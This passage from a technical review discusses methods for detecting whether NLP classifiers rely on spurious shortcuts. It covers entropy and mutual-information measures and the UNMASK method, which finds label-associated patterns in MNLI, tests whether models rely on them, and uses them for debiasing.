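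The results for natural bias in text are less clear. Bansal and colleagues used the RoBERTa models that Orgad and colleagues had trained to predict occupations from biographies. The model trained on the original data had the lowest entropy, as expected, but entropy did not rank the debiased models consistently. Mutual information did, in that it was higher in models with higher gender compression. But compression was only weakly related to biased behaviour in those models. The agreement between mutual information and compression therefore suggests that mutual information tracks how easily a probe can extract gender, but it is weaker evidence about whether the models rely on gender.

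A low entropy is also hard to interpret without another network to compare it with. If the target feature is simple, a network that learns it properly might have neurons as uniform as those of a network that learned a shortcut. The method can suggest which of several models trained for one task are more likely to have learned a shortcut, but it doesn't identify the shortcut.

UNMASK, the method Ravuru and Srivastava applied to MNLI, does name the cues. It prompts a language model to list surface patterns in 5,000 training examples, given in small batches without their labels. Each pattern comes with a line of code that checks whether a text has it. After repairing faulty code and merging duplicates, the method keeps patterns associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part.

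The next step is to check examples that have the pattern but not the label it usually accompanies. If the classifier predicts that label more often on these examples than on examples without the pattern, the pattern goes on to the final step. This comparison is close to measuring the s-only error, but the difference could still come from some other property of those examples. The final step therefore rewrites texts to remove the pattern and tests whether the prediction changes. The code that detects the pattern confirms that it is gone, and a second language model checks that the relation between the sentences has not changed.

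RoBERTa used fewer of the MNLI patterns than BERT because it ignored patterns associated with contradiction that BERT used. Dataset statistics alone could not have revealed this difference, because both models had the same training data. On sentiment classification, the method found patterns associated with the labels but none that the classifiers used, and debiasing against those patterns did not help.

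Ravuru and Srivastava also used the confirmed patterns for debiasing. They divided the training data into groups of equal size, and training on these groups raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.58 points. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, groups defined by code gave 70.1% accuracy on the worst-performing group, the same as groups based on human labels of who the comments mention.

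UNMASK can only find cues that a language model generates and that can be written as a line of code. Overlap and negation words qualify, but a hesitant tone probably doesn't. The rewriting is also confounded, because it often removes several patterns at once.

UNMASK tests reliance directly and doesn't use a probe, so it doesn't show how the model represents each cue. But its code could label every pair in MNLI for each pattern, and a researcher could use those labels to train a probe. They could then measure the description length of each of the ten patterns in BERT before fine-tuning and check whether the patterns that are easiest to extract have the largest effects after fine-tuning.
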